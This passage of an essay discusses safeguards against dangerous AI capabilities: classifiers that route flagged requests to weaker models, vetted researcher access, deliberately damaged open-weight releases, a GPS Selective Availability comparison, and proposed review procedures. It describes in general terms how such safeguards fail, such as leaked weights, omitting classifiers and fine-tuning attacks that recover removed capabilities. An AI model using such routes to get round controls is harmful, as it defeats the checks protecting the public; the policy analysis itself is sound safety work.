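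Small AI systems called classifiers make this possible by checking requests as they arrive. In the first version, a flagged request from a Fable user went to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on tests where the classifiers didn't intervene, and about as well as the weaker model where they did. This didn't require removing anything from the weights. The virologist with approved access loses little to the safeguards, which still apply to an anonymous attacker.

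Under this arrangement, someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher instead of how much damage is acceptable. A university laboratory will find it easier to prove its good intentions than a student or an amateur will. Biologists first got access by invitation. Research & Development World reports that Anthropic developed an early version of the programme with the American government for selected American organisations. By November others could apply. Users also give up some privacy, since Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Vetting can fail, because the person who misuses the model may be a trained scientist with an ordinary job.

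All of these problems are easier to fix than damage to a published file. Anthropic can approve an applicant it wrongly refused, withdraw access from one it wrongly trusted, or loosen a rule for everyone on the same day.

The arrangement fails once weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifiers. A developer could instead publish a damaged model and send the intact one only to approved researchers, but a single leaked copy would make the intact model available to everyone, and the developer couldn't revoke access.

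Keeping the intact version on the developer's servers for approved users, as SGTM would allow, is safer and still reduces the harm to legitimate work. It doesn't make the public version more resistant, so accepting the damage still requires evidence that it stops attackers. It also doesn't help the hospital in Iceland if it wanted an open-weight model so that it could keep patients' records on its own machines.

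Casper and colleagues discuss ways to release a model that is neither fully closed nor fully open. A developer can run some layers on its own servers and let users run the rest, but attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions, and nobody knows how much harder this gets as models grow. Tying a model to secure hardware requires equipment that many users don't have. Encrypting a model so that it can't run without the developer's help is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, about a hundredth the size of a small modern language model.

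They see these methods mainly as steps towards a full release. A period of limited access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards while it still can. The developer could also use that period to find out who suffers from the damage.

### How GPS users got the full signal back

The American government deliberately degraded a technology that millions of civilians used, and later reversed the decision. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its location from how long the signals took to arrive. From 1990 the Department of Defense added errors to the civilian signal so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons precisely. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, and occasionally more. Military receivers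 had keys that let them remove the errors.

In the terms used for models, this was damage at release with tiered access, and it had some of the same problems. During the Gulf War, the American military had too few of its own receivers and bought civilian ones, so the department temporarily turned the errors off.

Civilians also found a way to correct the errors. A station at a precisely known location can compare that location with its GPS position. If GPS puts it 60 metres too far east, receivers nearby are probably wrong by about the same amount, so the station broadcasts a correction and they subtract 60 metres. By the late 1990s the US government was paying both to add the errors and to remove them. Its Coast Guard was running a network of such stations, which reduced the error to less than 10 metres.

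In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, recommended ending Selective Availability, the errors deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. The next year the president issued a directive saying that the government intended to end it within a decade. The directive also required the president to decide each year from 2000 whether to continue it, with an assessment that the Secretary of Defense would prepare with the Secretary of Transportation and others. President Clinton announced its end on 1 May 2000, and the errors stopped that night. Civilian positions became up to ten times as accurate. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal everywhere.

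Several things made the decision reviewable. Anyone standing at a surveyed point could measure the loss of accuracy. The directive specified who had to decide and when, and it involved a department that represented civilian users. Most importantly, the government still controlled the satellites. It could restore full accuracy to every receiver at once, without anyone buying new equipment, and it could have brought the errors back if the decision had gone badly.

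Only some of this is possible with a released model. A developer can measure the loss, but this is harder because the damage may be spread over hundreds of subjects and outsiders need an undamaged copy for comparison. It can name a person to review the decision and set a date. It can also publish the full version later, but it can't undo that release or put the full version into products that people have already built. Each user has to replace the old file.

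A workaround also spreads further with AI models. The Coast Guard's corrections worked only near its stations and only while the stations kept broadcasting, whereas a recovered model works anywhere, and the person who made it has to upload it only once.

### What a defensible procedure would need

If no single party has the right to decide alone how much damage is acceptable, a developer or government that does so anyway should at least follow a procedure that others can check. Four requirements would help a lot, though there is a serious objection to each.

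The developer should publish scores for the model with and without the damage, separately for each affected subject. The scores should cover all three kinds of damage and the legitimate uses of whatever the developer removed on purpose. Without them, people guess, as they did when Fable 5 returned in July and many users insisted that it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside testing group took a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model.

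The tests need enough questions to detect a loss. If a model answers about half of n questions correctly, and the two versions' answers are independent, then chance alone can produce a difference of up to about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

in 95% of comparisons. That is 14 percentage points with 100 questions and 7 with 400. Giving both versions the same questions usually narrows the range, but a test with 20 questions on a subject would miss a lot.

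A detailed list of losses could also help an attacker by showing what the developer considers dangerous and where the removal was incomplete. The developer could publish results for virology as a whole and show more detailed results only to regulators and outside testers. This would reveal less to attackers, but virologists would know only that the model had become worse at their subject, not which parts of it were affected.

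Independent teams should attack both the damaged and undamaged versions of the model, using the same range of methods and settings, and publish how hard it was to recover the dangerous capabilities. Such tests are rare. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common standards, developers may design shallow safeguards that do well only on the tests they expect.

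However, testers have a few weeks while attackers have years, so a good result shows only that the damage slowed the attack methods known at release. The testers may also be reluctant to upset the company that pays them, so someone else should choose them or at least have the right to publish their findings. A test can't prove that damage will keep working, but it can show that damage is useless, which is more valuable to know when deciding whether to impose a loss.

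The people who lose most from the damage, such as vaccine researchers, security teams and small hospitals, should get to try the damaged model before release, and the developer should answer their objections in writing. They will notice problems that a standard test misses. A period of limited access would be a good time for these trials.

People who attend hearings tend to be organised and well funded, and a large drug company can explain its losses better than a student can. Future victims of an attack will not be there either, so someone has to speak for the public, as the consumer advocates appointed by some regulators do. The hearing should inform the decision without giving anyone a veto. Hearings also take time, and a rival that skips them may publish an undamaged model first.

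The developer should name the person responsible and set a date when the damage will end unless that person reviews it and gives reasons to continue. The date should be soon, and the review should happen even earlier if an equally capable rival appears or someone publishes an easy way to recover what the model lost.

For an open-weight model, though, a review can only reduce the damage. A cautious developer will therefore want to start with more damage than it expects to need, and each later review will involve an irreversible step that nobody is eager to approve. Making the damage end by default helps, because the responsible person then has to justify keeping it. The developer also has to store the intact model until the review, protect it from theft, and plan who will take charge of it if the company closes.
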